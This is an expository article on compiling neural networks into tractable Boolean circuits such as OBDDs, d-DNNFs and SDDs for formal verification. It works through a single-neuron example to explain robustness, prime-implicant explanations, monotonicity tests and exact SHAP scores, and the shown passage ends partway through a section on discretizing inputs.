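# Compiling neural networks into tractable logical circuits for verification

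## What it means to turn a neural network into a logical circuit

A neural network computes an output from a list of numbers by passing them through layers of small arithmetic units called neurons. If the inputs can take only finitely many values (pixels that are black or white, or medical tests that come back positive or negative) and the output is a yes-or-no decision, then a finite table with one row for each combination of input values fully describes the network's decisions. With a hundred on/off inputs, this table already has 2^100 rows, too many for anyone to read.

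Compiling the network means rewriting the table as a logical circuit, a graph of and-gates, or-gates and negations whose restricted structure makes chosen questions quick to answer. The main use is verification, which means establishing that a property holds for every input in a stated set, not just the ones tested. Typical questions are whether any input produces a forbidden decision, how many inputs do, and how few pixels must change in a given image before the network gets it wrong. These questions are very hard to answer directly on a network, but some of them take only a single pass over a suitable circuit. However, the circuit can be vastly larger than the original network, and most of the research is about preventing this.

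### A neuron as a table

The smallest case is one neuron with 0/1 inputs. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. With a step activation, the output is 1 if the sum reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Take a neuron with inputs A, B and C that outputs 1 exactly when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. It has eight possible inputs:

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Output |
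|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

A Boolean function is a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every combination of 0/1 inputs, so the last column is a Boolean function. When C is off, the neuron outputs 1 as soon as A or B is on. When C is on, it needs both. As a formula: not-C and (A or B), or C and A and B. (Equivalently, the neuron takes a majority vote among A, B and not-C.)

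The Boolean function no longer contains the neuron's arithmetic. The largest sum among the rows with output 0 is 0.10, and the smallest among the rows with output 1 is 0.95, so any threshold above 0.10 and no higher than 0.95 gives the same function. This is convenient, but the function keeps the neuron's decisions and drops its margins, so it treats an input that barely passed the same as one that passed easily.

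Neurons with 0/1 outputs can feed other neurons of the same kind, and a Boolean function of Boolean functions is also Boolean. Each yes-or-no output of such a network is therefore a Boolean function of the network's inputs, however many layers it has.

All of this applies to classifiers other than neurons. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, treats any classifier as a function from instances to classes, regardless of how it works inside. In one example there, a classifier computes the probability of pregnancy from three tests and answers yes if that probability is at least 0.90. A small decision graph without probabilities makes the same decision for all eight combinations of results. Numeric inputs need more care. If a decision tree compares age with two cut-points and body-mass index with three, it divides all patients into a finite set of twelve cells. A neural network with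 real-valued inputs has no such list of cut-points.

### The same function as a diagram

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) represents a Boolean function as a flow chart. Each node tests one variable and has two exits, one for 0 and one for 1. Every path ends at 0 or 1 and tests variables in the same order, each at most once.

For the example neuron, take the order A, B, C. The chart starts at A. If A is 0, it moves to a node for B, where B = 0 gives the answer 0 and B = 1 leads to a node for C. If A is 1, it moves to a different node for B, where B = 1 gives the answer 1 and B = 0 leads to the same node for C. At that node, C = 0 gives 1 and C = 1 gives 0. The chart has four tests, while a full tree over three variables would have seven.

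The saving comes from the shared node. A path reaches C only when exactly one of A and B is on, and which one it was no longer matters. Bryant (1986), in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, proved that each function has exactly one such diagram once the variable order is fixed and duplicate and unnecessary nodes are removed. We can therefore check whether two networks make the same decision on every input by comparing their reduced diagrams under the same order.

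### Decomposability, or why satisfiability becomes easy

The formula for the neuron is also a circuit. Its top gate is an or-gate, which takes two and-gates as inputs. One and-gate joins not-C to another or-gate over A and B. The other joins A, B and C. Negation applies only to single variables, so the circuit is in negation normal form (NNF).

Negation normal form (NNF) alone does not make a circuit easier to analyze. Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, examined eight kinds of query, including satisfiability (does any input give 1?) and model counting (how many inputs do?), and found that unrestricted NNF circuits support none of them in polynomial time unless P = NP. Ordinary hard formulas, such as long lists of clauses, are already in NNF, so tractability has to come from further restrictions.

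Decomposability is the most helpful restriction. A circuit is decomposable if the inputs of each and-gate share no variables, and a decomposable NNF circuit is called a DNNF. The neuron's circuit is decomposable because one and-gate combines not-C with an expression in only A and B, and the other combines C, A and B, which are three different variables.

Satisfiability can now be checked in one pass from the bottom up. A single variable can be true, and so can its negation. An or-gate can output 1 if at least one of its inputs can. An and-gate can output 1 if all its inputs can, because decomposability ensures that they share no variables. For example, if one input has a satisfying setting of C and the other has a satisfying setting of A and B, the two settings can be combined without conflict.

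Without decomposability, the pass can give a wrong answer. Suppose someone wants to know whether the neuron can output 1 while C is on and A and B are not both on, and joins the neuron's circuit to that condition with a new and-gate. The gate is not decomposable because its two branches share all three variables. Each branch is satisfiable on its own: the neuron's circuit with only A on, and the condition with A and C on and B off. The bottom-up rule therefore returns yes, but the table shows that no assignment satisfies both.

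The right way to check the condition is to fix variables at the leaves, which never damages decomposability. Both and-gates output 0 when C is 1 and A is 0, and also when C is 1 and B is 0. These two settings cover the condition, so no violating input exists.

### Determinism, or why counting becomes easy

Counting a circuit's satisfying inputs requires more. *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) presents a rule that assigns 1 to every variable and negated variable at the leaves, multiplies at and-gates and adds at or-gates. The result at the top should be the number of satisfying inputs.

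The neuron's circuit as written gives a count of 3, but the correct count is 4. The or-gate over A and B gives 1 + 1 = 2, the and-gate with not-C keeps it at 2, and the other and-gate adds 1.

Two things went wrong. First, the branch "A" mentions only A, although it stands for two settings of the pair, since B may be on or off. Smoothness rules this out by requiring the inputs of each or-gate to mention the same variables. It is easy to restore by replacing A with "A and (B or not-B)" and doing the same for B. The or-gate then gets 2 + 2 = 4 and the total rises to 5, which is too high. The second problem is that the setting with A and B both on satisfies both branches, so the sum counts it twice.

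Determinism removes the double count. A circuit is deterministic if at most one input of each or-gate can be true at a time. Rewrite "A or B" as "A, or else not-A and B". The branches can no longer overlap, and the count goes through:

- "A and (B or not-B)" gives 1 × 2 = 2.
- "not-A and B" gives 1 × 1 = 1, so the or-gate above them gets 3.
- The and-gate with not-C gives 1 × 3 = 3.
- "C and A and B" gives 1.
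- The top or-gate, whose branches disagree about C and so never overlap, gives 3 + 1 = 4.

The result is four of eight inputs, as in the table. A circuit that is both decomposable and deterministic is called a d-DNNF. The name doesn't include smoothness because a program can always add it with modest overhead.

The same pass answers related questions. Setting not-C to 0 gives the count with C on, which is 1. Replacing the ones with probabilities gives the probability that the neuron outputs 1. For example, if A and B are each on half the time, C is on a tenth of the time, and the three are independent, that probability is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. For three inputs, it would be simpler to read the answers from a short table. A table for two hundred inputs would be too large to write out, but the pass still visits each wire of the circuit only once.

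### From OBDDs to SDDs

Every OBDD is a d-DNNF in a different notation, with the added restriction that its variables follow a fixed order. Each node that tests X is equivalent to "(not-X and the 0-branch) or (X and the 1-branch)". The or-gate is deterministic because X can't be both on and off, and the and-gates are decomposable because no path tests X again further down.

A sentential decision diagram (SDD) keeps much of that order but branches on several variables at once. A binary tree over the variables, which the literature calls a vtree, dictates how they split into groups. Put A and B on the left of the tree and C on the right. The SDD for the neuron sorts the settings of A and B into cases and attaches to each case a condition on C:

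- A and B both on: output 1 whatever C is.
- Exactly one of them on: output 1 if C is off.
- Neither on: output 0.

The cases, called primes, must cover every setting of the left-hand variables without overlapping, and the conditions attached to them are called subs. Counting works as before. The case with both on contributes 1 × 2, the case with exactly one on contributes 2 × 1, and the last contributes nothing, which again makes 4. Darwiche (2011) introduced this form in *SDD* and pointed out that every OBDD is already an SDD, so switching to SDDs loses nothing. For some functions, the smallest OBDD is exponentially larger than an SDD. Berkholz and Micun (2026), in *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits*, work with a more general form, deterministic DNNFs that follow a vtree but need not sort their cases so strictly. These can be strictly more compact than SDDs, but negation and disjunction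 are no longer easy. The right form depends on the question and has to be chosen before compiling.

### Three meanings of "circuit"

Much confusion about this subject comes from the word itself.

Any network with discrete inputs and activations can be converted directly into a logical circuit. Each neuron becomes a set of gates that adds up its weighted inputs and compares the sum with the threshold, and these sets are connected in the same way as the neurons. The resulting circuit is exact and not much larger than the network, but it is nearly useless for the questions above because its structure is unrestricted. Neurons in the same layer usually share inputs, so when a later neuron combines the outputs of two of these neurons, some and-gate joins branches that share variables, and the circuit is not decomposable.

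A tractable circuit computes the same function with the restrictions in force, but restoring them can make the circuit much larger. Darwiche and Marquis give the standard repair for an and-gate whose branches share variables: make a separate copy of both branches for every setting of the shared variables. Ten shared variables can require up to 1,024 copies, and a hundred can require more than 10^30. Cleverer methods often produce far smaller circuits. However, Darwiche and Marquis report that no method can turn every formula into a polynomial-size form that allows even basic entailment questions to be answered quickly, unless complexity classes collapse in a way that theorists consider very unlikely. A claim that a network "is" a logical circuit could therefore refer to a tractable circuit or to one without these restrictions.

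In mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer what goes on inside networks, "circuit" instead means a subset of the network's own parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, traces this usage to a "Circuits" research programme that Olah and colleagues began in 2020. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's components and connections. The subgraph counts as a faithful explanation of a task if the model behaves the same on a dataset for that task after researchers switch off everything outside it. The term "model component circuit" is clumsier but less likely to be confused with a logical circuit.

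The example neuron shows how much the notions differ. If we keep the wires from A and B and fix the wire from C at zero, the remaining fragment computes "A or B". On a dataset in which C is always off, this fragment matches the full neuron perfectly, so it is a faithful circuit by the usual test. But on the full set of eight possible inputs, it is wrong twice, both times with C on. An exactly compiled circuit can't make such errors because, by definition, it agrees with the network on every input. But it need not resemble anything inside the network, so it may be of little help to someone who wants to know how the network works.

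Guarantees can also be proved about model component circuits, without building a logical circuit. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) place a copy of the model component circuit, a chosen subgraph, beside the full vision network and feed both the same input. They then use a neural network verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs over a continuous region of inputs.

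### Compiling is not the same as solving

Once a network has become a formula, a SAT solver can check it more directly, without compilation. The solver is a program that searches for one assignment that makes a formula true. Given the neuron's formula together with "C on, and A and B not both on", it will report that no assignment makes both true, which settles the question.

Compiling is usually not worthwhile for answering a single yes-or-no question. Compiling into a DNNF also settles satisfiability, so it can't be easier in general than deciding satisfiability, and it is often much harder. Darwiche and Marquis define compilation targets to exclude forms whose only advantage is making satisfiability easy to test, because a single test would not justify the work of compiling.

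Compiling a network into a circuit helps when we need to run many queries or count inputs. The hard computation happens once, offline, and every later query runs in time polynomial in the size of the circuit. Counting matters because a solver that returns one bad input doesn't show how many others exist. It is also harder than finding a single solution. Deciding whether a list of clauses has a satisfying assignment is NP-complete, while counting the assignments is #P-complete. Amarilli and Capelli (2024) note in *Tractable Circuits in Database Theory* that even roughly approximating the count is NP-hard when every clause has two variables and no negation.

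The approaches are more similar than they look. Amarilli and Capelli also observe that compiled forms often correspond to the trace of an algorithm. A search program that explores every branch, reuses the results of branches it has already met, and records its steps has more or less written out a circuit. The approaches differ in whether that record is kept and whether it fits in memory.

### Where the idea came from

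This work began in chip design, where engineers needed to check whether a circuit matched its specification. Their programs for manipulating Boolean formulas often ran well and then suddenly ran out of memory. Bryant made performance more predictable by requiring a fixed variable order in an existing kind of decision diagram, so that combining two diagrams takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes. Bryant also acknowledged that a diagram's size can depend heavily on the order, that finding the best order is intractable, and that the diagram for the outputs of an integer multiplier grows exponentially with the word size under every order.

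By 2002 there were many competing forms, and Darwiche and Marquis compared more than a dozen of them on how compact they are and which operations they support efficiently. Their comparison includes NNF, DNNF, d-DNNF and OBDD, as defined above, and shows that each added restriction tends to make circuits larger.

A year later, *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) moved from formulas that people write to classifiers that machines learn. It compiled naive Bayes classifiers, which start from a prior score, add a weight for each piece of evidence and output yes if the total reaches a threshold. With yes-or-no evidence, such a classifier is equivalent to the neuron above. The compilation algorithm tests the inputs in order, keeps a running total and merges two partial paths whenever their totals give the same decisions for every setting of the remaining inputs.

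In the example neuron, the total at C is 0.95 if only B is on and 1.15 if only A is on. For any total of at least 0.52 and below 1.57, the remaining function is not-C. Both paths therefore lead to the same node, the shared test of C in the diagram above.

Merging doesn't make compilation easy in general. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) proved that compiling even a naive Bayes classifier into an ordered decision diagram is NP-hard. It also extended the method to classifiers with a richer tree structure.

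Neural networks followed almost immediately, when researchers in 2018 wrote binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, exactly as Boolean formulas. In March 2019, Choi, Shi and colleagues (2019) presented the compilation programme at a workshop on neural network verification in *Compiling Neural Networks into Tractable Boolean Circuits*. Shih (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers*, gave algorithms that compile both Bayesian network classifiers and binarized networks into tractable decision diagrams. A loose precedent dates from the 1990s, when researchers extracted finite-state automata from recurrent networks, as described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

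### The procedure

In outline, someone who wants to verify a network this way does the following.

1. Decide which questions the circuit must answer, and choose the most compact form that makes them cheap.
2. Encode the inputs as 0/1 variables and make the network discrete, either by training it with two-valued weights and activations or by replacing its activations with steps.
3. Compile each neuron into a small tractable circuit over its own inputs.
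4. Combine the neuron circuits layer by layer into one circuit over the network's inputs, restoring decomposability and determinism along the way.
5. If the circuit outgrows the available memory, try another variable order, restrict the inputs to a smaller region, or settle for an approximation.
6. Run the queries.
7. Check the circuit against the network, and record the inputs for which the answers hold.

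## Choosing the question and the circuit form that answers it

The first step in the procedure above is to match the circuit form to the questions, as Darwiche and Marquis advise. A form with more restrictions than the questions require wastes space, which is usually the resource that runs out.

A regulator may want to know whether a loan network with yes-or-no inputs ever refuses an applicant who has a steady job and no debts. We can fix those two inputs and look for a setting of the others that leads to a refusal. A DNNF can be enough for this. If the regulator wants to know what share of all possible applicants the network refuses, we have to count the refusals, which requires a d-DNNF. If the bank retrains the network and must show that it still approves everyone the old one approved, we have to test whether one circuit implies the other, which calls for an SDD or an OBDD.

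### What each form makes easy

Darwiche and Marquis separate queries, which return information about a circuit, from transformations, which return a new circuit. Conditioning, conjunction and negation are transformations.

| Operation | DNNF | d-DNNF | SDD | OBDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability: does any input give 1? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Do some fixed input values force output 0? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
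| Do some fixed input values force output 1? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Validity: does every input give 1? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Model counting: how many inputs give 1? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Equivalence of two circuits | no | open | yes | yes |
| Implication between two circuits | no | no | yes | yes |
| Conditioning: fixing inputs at 0 or 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Negation | no | open | yes | yes |
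| Conjunction of two circuits | no | no | yes | yes |
| Conjunction of any number of circuits | no | no | no | no |
| Size | most compact | larger for some functions | can be exponentially larger than a d-DNNF | can be exponentially larger than an SDD |

"Yes" means a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "no" means none does unless P = NP. "Open" marks two questions that Darwiche and Marquis left unresolved, though they note that a randomized algorithm can test two d-DNNFs for equivalence in polynomial time. For operations on two circuits, the entries apply when both SDDs follow the same vtree or both OBDDs follow the same variable order.

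SDDs were introduced after Darwiche and Marquis drew up their map. Vinall-Smeeth (2024), in *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation*, lists conjunction, disjunction and negation among the operations that SDDs support in polynomial time. Most of the rest of the column follows because every SDD is a d-DNNF. To test whether f implies g, we negate g, conjoin the result with f and check that the conjunction is unsatisfiable. To test whether f and g are equivalent, we test implication in both directions.

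As the DNNF column shows, a DNNF makes it easy to check that some fixed values force output 0, but not that they force output 1. Suppose we want to verify that every applicant with a steady job and no debts is approved. A DNNF that outputs 1 for approvals doesn't help, but with one that outputs 1 for refusals, we can fix the two values and check that the circuit is unsatisfiable. For a one-sided property like this, it is better to compile the decision that must not happen. A more complicated condition, such as "at least two of these five risk factors", can be added to the formula before compilation. The compiled circuit needs to support efficient conjunction only if the conditions are not known in advance.

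Supporting these extra operations can require a larger circuit. d-DNNFs that follow a vtree can be more compact than SDDs, which was an open question from at least 2015 until Vinall-Smeeth settled it. Some functions have a vtree-following d-DNNF of size n, but every such circuit for the negated function has size at least about n^(log n), up to lower-order factors in the exponent. This grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. These functions can't have small SDDs, since negating a small SDD would give a small circuit for the negation. Someone who needs to examine both of a network's decisions therefore has a reason to use an SDD, even if it is larger.

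### How hard the questions are

The robustness of an input is the smallest number of input values that must change to change the network's decision. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) uses robustness to show how much questions about a network differ in difficulty. Deciding whether a given input keeps its label under every change of up to k values is coNP-complete. A single counterexample refutes the claim, so this is the kind of problem SAT solvers handle. Deciding whether the average robustness over all possible inputs labelled 1 reaches a given value is PP-hard, where PP is the class of majority questions, such as whether most inputs satisfy a formula.

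To prove PP-hardness, take any formula f over n variables, add a new variable L, and consider "f and L". Switching L off makes any satisfying input fail, so each satisfying input has robustness 1. The robustness values therefore sum to the number of inputs that satisfy f, and computing their average gives that count.

Shi and colleagues place both questions in the sequence of complexity classes NP ⊆ PP ⊆ NP^PP ⊆ PP^PP. A typical NP^PP question is whether some setting of a chosen group of inputs makes the network output 1 for most settings of the rest. The corresponding PP^PP question is whether most settings of the group make the network output 1 for most settings of the rest. Satisfiability and majority questions can be answered on a smooth d-DNNF in time linear in its size, and all four kinds can be answered on SDDs with further restrictions.

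This ranking largely determines whether compilation is worthwhile. A SAT solver is enough to find one input's robustness. We write down the network's formula, add the conditions that the new input differs from the given one in at most k places and gets the other label, and try different values of k. With 256 pixels, binary search over k takes about nine solver calls. Shi and colleagues say that SAT-based approaches are inherently more scalable than theirs, and that compilation is justified by the more powerful analyses it allows, such as those that need counting.

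Skipping both methods and working on the network itself would be convenient. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines what that would involve by comparing free binary decision diagrams (FBDDs), single neurons and multilayer networks with ReLU activations, all with 0/1 inputs. An FBDD tests each variable at most once on any path but may use different orders on different paths, so decision trees and OBDDs are special cases.

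| Question | FBDD | Single neuron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can k or fewer flips change the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these input values fix the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Can some k or fewer of the input values fix the decision? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give 1? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

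(Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder than NP-complete ones, because even checking a proposed solution can take an NP-type search.)

For a single neuron, robustness is easy to compute but counting is hard. One can find the nearest input with the other label by ranking the inputs by how far flipping each one moves the weighted sum toward the threshold, then flipping them in that order until the label changes. The neuron from the previous section outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. With A and B on and C off, the sum is 2.10. Flipping A lowers it to 0.95, which is still above the threshold, and flipping C as well lowers it to −0.10, so the robustness is 2. Counting the inputs that reach the threshold is #P-complete even for one neuron, since it amounts to counting solutions of a knapsack problem. If the weights are small whole numbers, counting is easy for a neuron, but not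 for a multilayer network.

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, found an even sharper contrast across nine queries, including counting, finding a nearest input with the other label and testing for irrelevant inputs. All nine are tractable on decision trees, but unless P = NP, none is tractable on random forests, boosted trees, multilayer networks with step activations or binarized networks. For networks, this follows because any list of clauses can be turned into an equivalent network in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any of these queries on networks would also decide satisfiability in polynomial time.

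These are worst-case results, with running time measured against the size of the representation. A tree that makes the same decisions as a network may be so large that even an algorithm polynomial in the tree's size is impractical. Barceló and colleagues also used parameterized complexity, which tracks how running time depends on one chosen quantity, to separate networks by depth. Under a standard kind of assumption, and with limits on the precision of the weights, finding a nearby input with the other label is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) applies parameterized complexity to decision trees, decision sets and decision lists.

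### Finding the nearest input with the other label

On an OBDD, one pass from the bottom up gives an input's robustness. Shi and colleagues take the method from earlier work by Shih, Choi and Darwiche on Bayesian network classifiers. Each node gets a number, which is the fewest flips needed to get from that node to an end point with the other label:

r(node) = min{ r(child for the input's own value), 1 + r(child for the opposite value) }

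An end point gets infinity if its label matches the input's, and 0 otherwise. If a path skips a variable, that variable adds nothing to the path's total.

The neuron's diagram tests A, then B, then C, and has one B node for each value of A. The input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 has label 1, so the target is the end point 0.

- At the C node, keeping C = 0 leads to output 1, at a cost of infinity. Flipping it leads to output 0, at a cost of 1. The node gets 1.
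- At the B node reached when A = 1, keeping B = 1 leads to output 1. Flipping it costs 1 and leads to the C node, for a total of 2. The node gets 2.
- At the B node reached when A = 0, keeping B = 1 leads to the C node, at a cost of 1. Flipping it costs 1 and leads straight to output 0. The node gets 1.
- At the A node, keeping A = 1 costs 2, and flipping it costs 1 + 1 = 2. The robustness is 2.

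This agrees with the calculation from the weights. Following the minimizing choice at each node back down also produces an input with the other label, such as the one with all three inputs off. The pass visits each node once, and Barceló and colleagues show that it works unchanged on FBDDs.

A DNNF is enough for a version of the same method. Each leaf gets the value 0 if it agrees with the input and 1 if it doesn't. And-gates add the values of their branches, and or-gates take the smallest. Decomposability guarantees that the branches of an and-gate never flip the same variable, so the sum counts each flip once. Determinism isn't needed, because an assignment that satisfies two branches of an or-gate doesn't change the minimum, though it would make a count wrong. The result is the distance to the nearest input that satisfies the circuit, so for inputs labelled 1 we need a DNNF of the negated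 function.

### Average robustness over all inputs

With 256 pixels there are 2^256 possible inputs, too many to run this pass on each one and average the results. Shi and colleagues instead sort the inputs by robustness without listing them. Their algorithm handles the inputs labelled 1 as follows.

1. Let h₁ be the network's Boolean function f. It contains every input labelled 1, and each of these has robustness of at least 1.
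2. For each variable X, condition h₁ on X = 1 and on X = 0, and conjoin the two results. An input satisfies this conjunction if it stays in h₁ whatever the value of X.
3. Conjoin these results over all variables to get h₂, which contains the inputs that no single flip can push out of h₁. They have robustness of at least 2.
4. Count the inputs in "h₁ and not h₂". They have robustness of exactly 1.
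5. Repeat from h₂ to get h₃, and so on, until nothing is left. Multiply each count by its robustness and add up the products.

Running the algorithm again on the negation of f covers the inputs labelled 0. Dividing the combined total by 2^n gives the average.

For the neuron, h₁ contains four inputs. Conditioning on A gives "B or not-C" when A is on and "B and not-C" when A is off, and their conjunction is "B and not-C". Conditioning on B gives "A and not-C", and conditioning on C gives "A and B". All three hold only when A and B are on and C is off, so h₂ contains only that input. The other three inputs in h₁ have robustness 1. Flipping any value of the input in h₂ takes it out of h₂, so h₃ is empty and that input has robustness 2. The total for label 1 is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5.

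Likewise, three of the negated function's inputs have robustness 1, and the one with A and B off and C on has robustness 2. The average robustness over all eight inputs is (5 + 5)/8 = 1.25 flips. The algorithm also finds the most robust inputs, since they are the ones left in the last non-empty set.

The conjunctions are the main weakness. Each round conjoins two conditioned circuits per variable, or 512 circuits for a 256-pixel image. Conjoining two SDDs of sizes s and t takes time proportional to s × t, but the result can be as large as that product and becomes an input to the next conjunction. Shi and colleagues warn that the whole sequence can take exponential time.

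No conjunction procedure can avoid this problem in general unless P = NP. A single clause is easy to write as an SDD, so if we could conjoin any number of SDDs in polynomial time, we could compile any list of clauses and check its satisfiability in polynomial time. Even a small compiled SDD may therefore be impractical to analyze this way. Shi and colleagues nevertheless ran the algorithm to completion on two 256-pixel digit classifiers with similar accuracy, whose averages were 11.77 and 3.62 flips.

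Such an average gives every pattern of pixels equal weight, and nearly all patterns look like static. It describes the function as a whole and is only indirect evidence of how the network will behave on the images people give it. On test images, the gap between the two digit classifiers was much smaller. *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies the complexity of explanation queries limited to inputs from the data distribution.

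### Which input values fix a decision

A prime-implicant explanation, which Darwiche calls a sufficient reason, is a set of values from an input that guarantees the decision whatever the other values are, and that no longer does so if any value is removed. When A and B are on and C is off, the example neuron outputs 1, and this decision has three such explanations: A and B on, A on and C off, or B on and C off. If all three inputs are on, the only explanation is that A and B are on.

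Some descriptions call this the "smallest" set, which can mean either that no value can be dropped or that no other explanation has fewer values. Suppose a network computes "A, or B and D", and all three inputs are on. "A on" is a prime-implicant explanation. So is "B and D on", although it is larger, because neither value is enough without the other. Finding one prime-implicant explanation is easy on an OBDD or d-DNNF. We start with the complete input, try dropping each value in turn, and leave it out if the remaining values still force the decision. This takes one check per input. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding an explanation with the fewest values is NP-complete even on a decision tree, so compilation doesn't make that problem easy.

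To explain how a decision could change, Darwiche defines a necessary reason as a minimal condition on the input such that at least one way of violating it flips the decision. For the neuron with A and B on and C off, one necessary reason is "A on or B on", because switching both off changes the output to 0. With yes-or-no inputs, the number of values in the shortest necessary reason equals the input's robustness, which is two here. Darwiche also describes a single formula, the complete reason, that contains all the sufficient and necessary reasons for a decision. A program can compute it on an OBDD in linear time, but it may be too complicated for people to read.

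The guarantees can reveal alarming behavior in a network. Shi and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with 98.74% accuracy on test images. For one correctly classified zero, they found an explanation consisting of three white pixels. An eighth of all possible images have those three pixels white, and the network classifies all of them as zeros. The researchers set the other 253 pixels to make an image that looks like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero. They could construct this image directly from the explanation because a prime-implicant explanation has no exceptions. Sampling methods such as Anchors instead look for values that make a decision highly likely under some distribution.

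### Inputs that should only push one way, or not at all

Some properties concern a single input's effect on the whole function. For example, a bank that grants a loan to an applicant with a modest income should not refuse the same applicant with a higher one. Audemard and colleagues treat this as a monotonicity test. A function is monotone in X if switching X on never changes the output from 1 to 0, which means that the function with X = 0 implies the function with X = 1. The neuron computes "B and not-C" when A is off and "B or not-C" when A is on. The first implies the second, so the neuron is monotone in A. The implication is reversed for C, so switching C on can only change the output from 1 to 0.

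An input is irrelevant if it never affects the output, which means that the functions obtained by setting it to true and to false are equivalent. Checking this equivalence can serve as a test for bias, because a decision should not depend on a protected characteristic. However, the test finds only direct dependence, and other inputs may carry the same information.

These tests can require more than a d-DNNF. For any two d-DNNFs g and h that do not mention X, the formula "not-X and g, or X and h" is also a d-DNNF, and it is monotone in X exactly when g implies h. Testing implication between d-DNNFs is intractable, so testing monotonicity is too. Both tests take polynomial time on SDDs and OBDDs. In the network for zeros and ones, Shi and colleagues found that most pixels could push the decision in only one direction. They also found that a block of pixels near the middle of the image had no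 effect, because the output didn't depend on the one filter that read them.

### Exact Shapley scores

Shapley scores divide the credit for a decision among the inputs. The calculation starts with every input unknown and random, then reveals the actual values one at a time. An input's score, known as its SHAP score, is the average change in the probability that the output is 1 when that input's value is revealed, taken over all possible orders. With n inputs there are n! orders, so practical tools usually approximate the scores.

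Arenas, Barceló and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) that exact SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time on deterministic and decomposable circuits if the unknown inputs are independent. Their method groups sets of revealed inputs by size. For each gate and each size k, it adds up, over every choice of k variables below the gate, the probability that the gate outputs 1 when those variables have their actual values and the rest are random.

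- A leaf for variable Y has two entries: the probability that Y is 1, and Y's actual value.
- A negation subtracts each entry from the number of possible choices of that size.
- An or-gate adds the lists of its branches. This requires determinism, and also smoothness or an equivalent correction.
- An and-gate multiplies entries from its two branches and adds up the products whose sizes have the same total. This requires decomposability, which makes the branches independent.

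To score X, the algorithm computes the final list once with X fixed at 1, giving γ₀, γ₁ and so on, and once with X fixed at 0, giving δ₀, δ₁ and so on. If e is X's actual value and p the probability that X is 1, then

score(X) = (e − p) × Σₖ [k!(n − k − 1)!/n!] × (γₖ − δₖ)

This example computes A's score for the neuron when A is on, B and C are off, and every unknown input is on half the time. With A fixed at 0, the neuron computes "B and not-C". The list for B is (1/2, 0) and the list for not-C is (1/2, 1), so the and-gate gets (1/4, 1/2, 0). With A fixed at 1, the neuron computes "B or not-C", which is the negation of "not-B and C". That and-gate also gets (1/4, 1/2, 0), and subtracting this list from (1, 2, 1) to negate it gives (3/4, 3/2, 1). The differences between the two cases are 1/2, 1 and 1. Weighting them by 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 gives a sum of 2/3, and multiplying by 1 − 1/2 gives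 a score of 1/3.

C also scores 1/3 because it is off, and B scores −1/6 because being off makes an output of 1 less likely. The scores add up to 1/2, which is the actual output of 1 minus the neuron's average output of 1/2.

Apart from the extra time for arithmetic on large fractions, the time per input is proportional to the circuit's size times n². The circuit still has to be small enough to build, which for a neural network depends heavily on the network's width. Arenas and colleagues also proved that dropping either determinism or decomposability makes exact scores #P-hard to compute, so these requirements are not specific to their algorithm. Formulas that are an "or" of simple "and" terms are decomposable but not necessarily deterministic. An efficient randomized algorithm can approximate their model count, but under widely believed assumptions, none can approximate their Shapley scores,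 and no efficient algorithm can tell which of two inputs has the higher score.

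## Making the network discrete and compiling one neuron

The queries described so far need a network whose inputs and internal signals take only the values 0 and 1. Most trained networks instead take grey-scale images or decimal measurements as input and pass continuous values between layers. Discretizing the inputs and activations turns such a network into a Boolean function. The weights, usually stored to many digits, can stay as decimals, like those of the example neuron, but they largely determine how big a neuron's diagram can get.

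### Inputs, activations and weights

The simplest way to discretize an input is to compare it with a cut-off. Shi and colleagues turned 16-by-16 grey-scale digits into black-and-white images this way. The cut-off can differ from pixel to pixel. In *On Training Neurons with Bounded Compilations*, Kennedy, Kindo and Choi (2023) calculated each pixel's average brightness separately for images of two digits and set that pixel's cut-off halfway between the averages.

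If one cut-off loses too much detail, thermometer coding uses several. With cut-offs at 64, 128 and 192, a brightness of 150 becomes 1, 1, 0, because it reaches the first two but not the third. Each extra cut-off adds a variable for every pixel and creates impossible combinations, since no brightness reaches 192 without reaching 64. Only four of the eight patterns over three bits can occur, so a plain model count would include images that can't exist. To exclude them, we have to add the condition that each bit implies the one before it.

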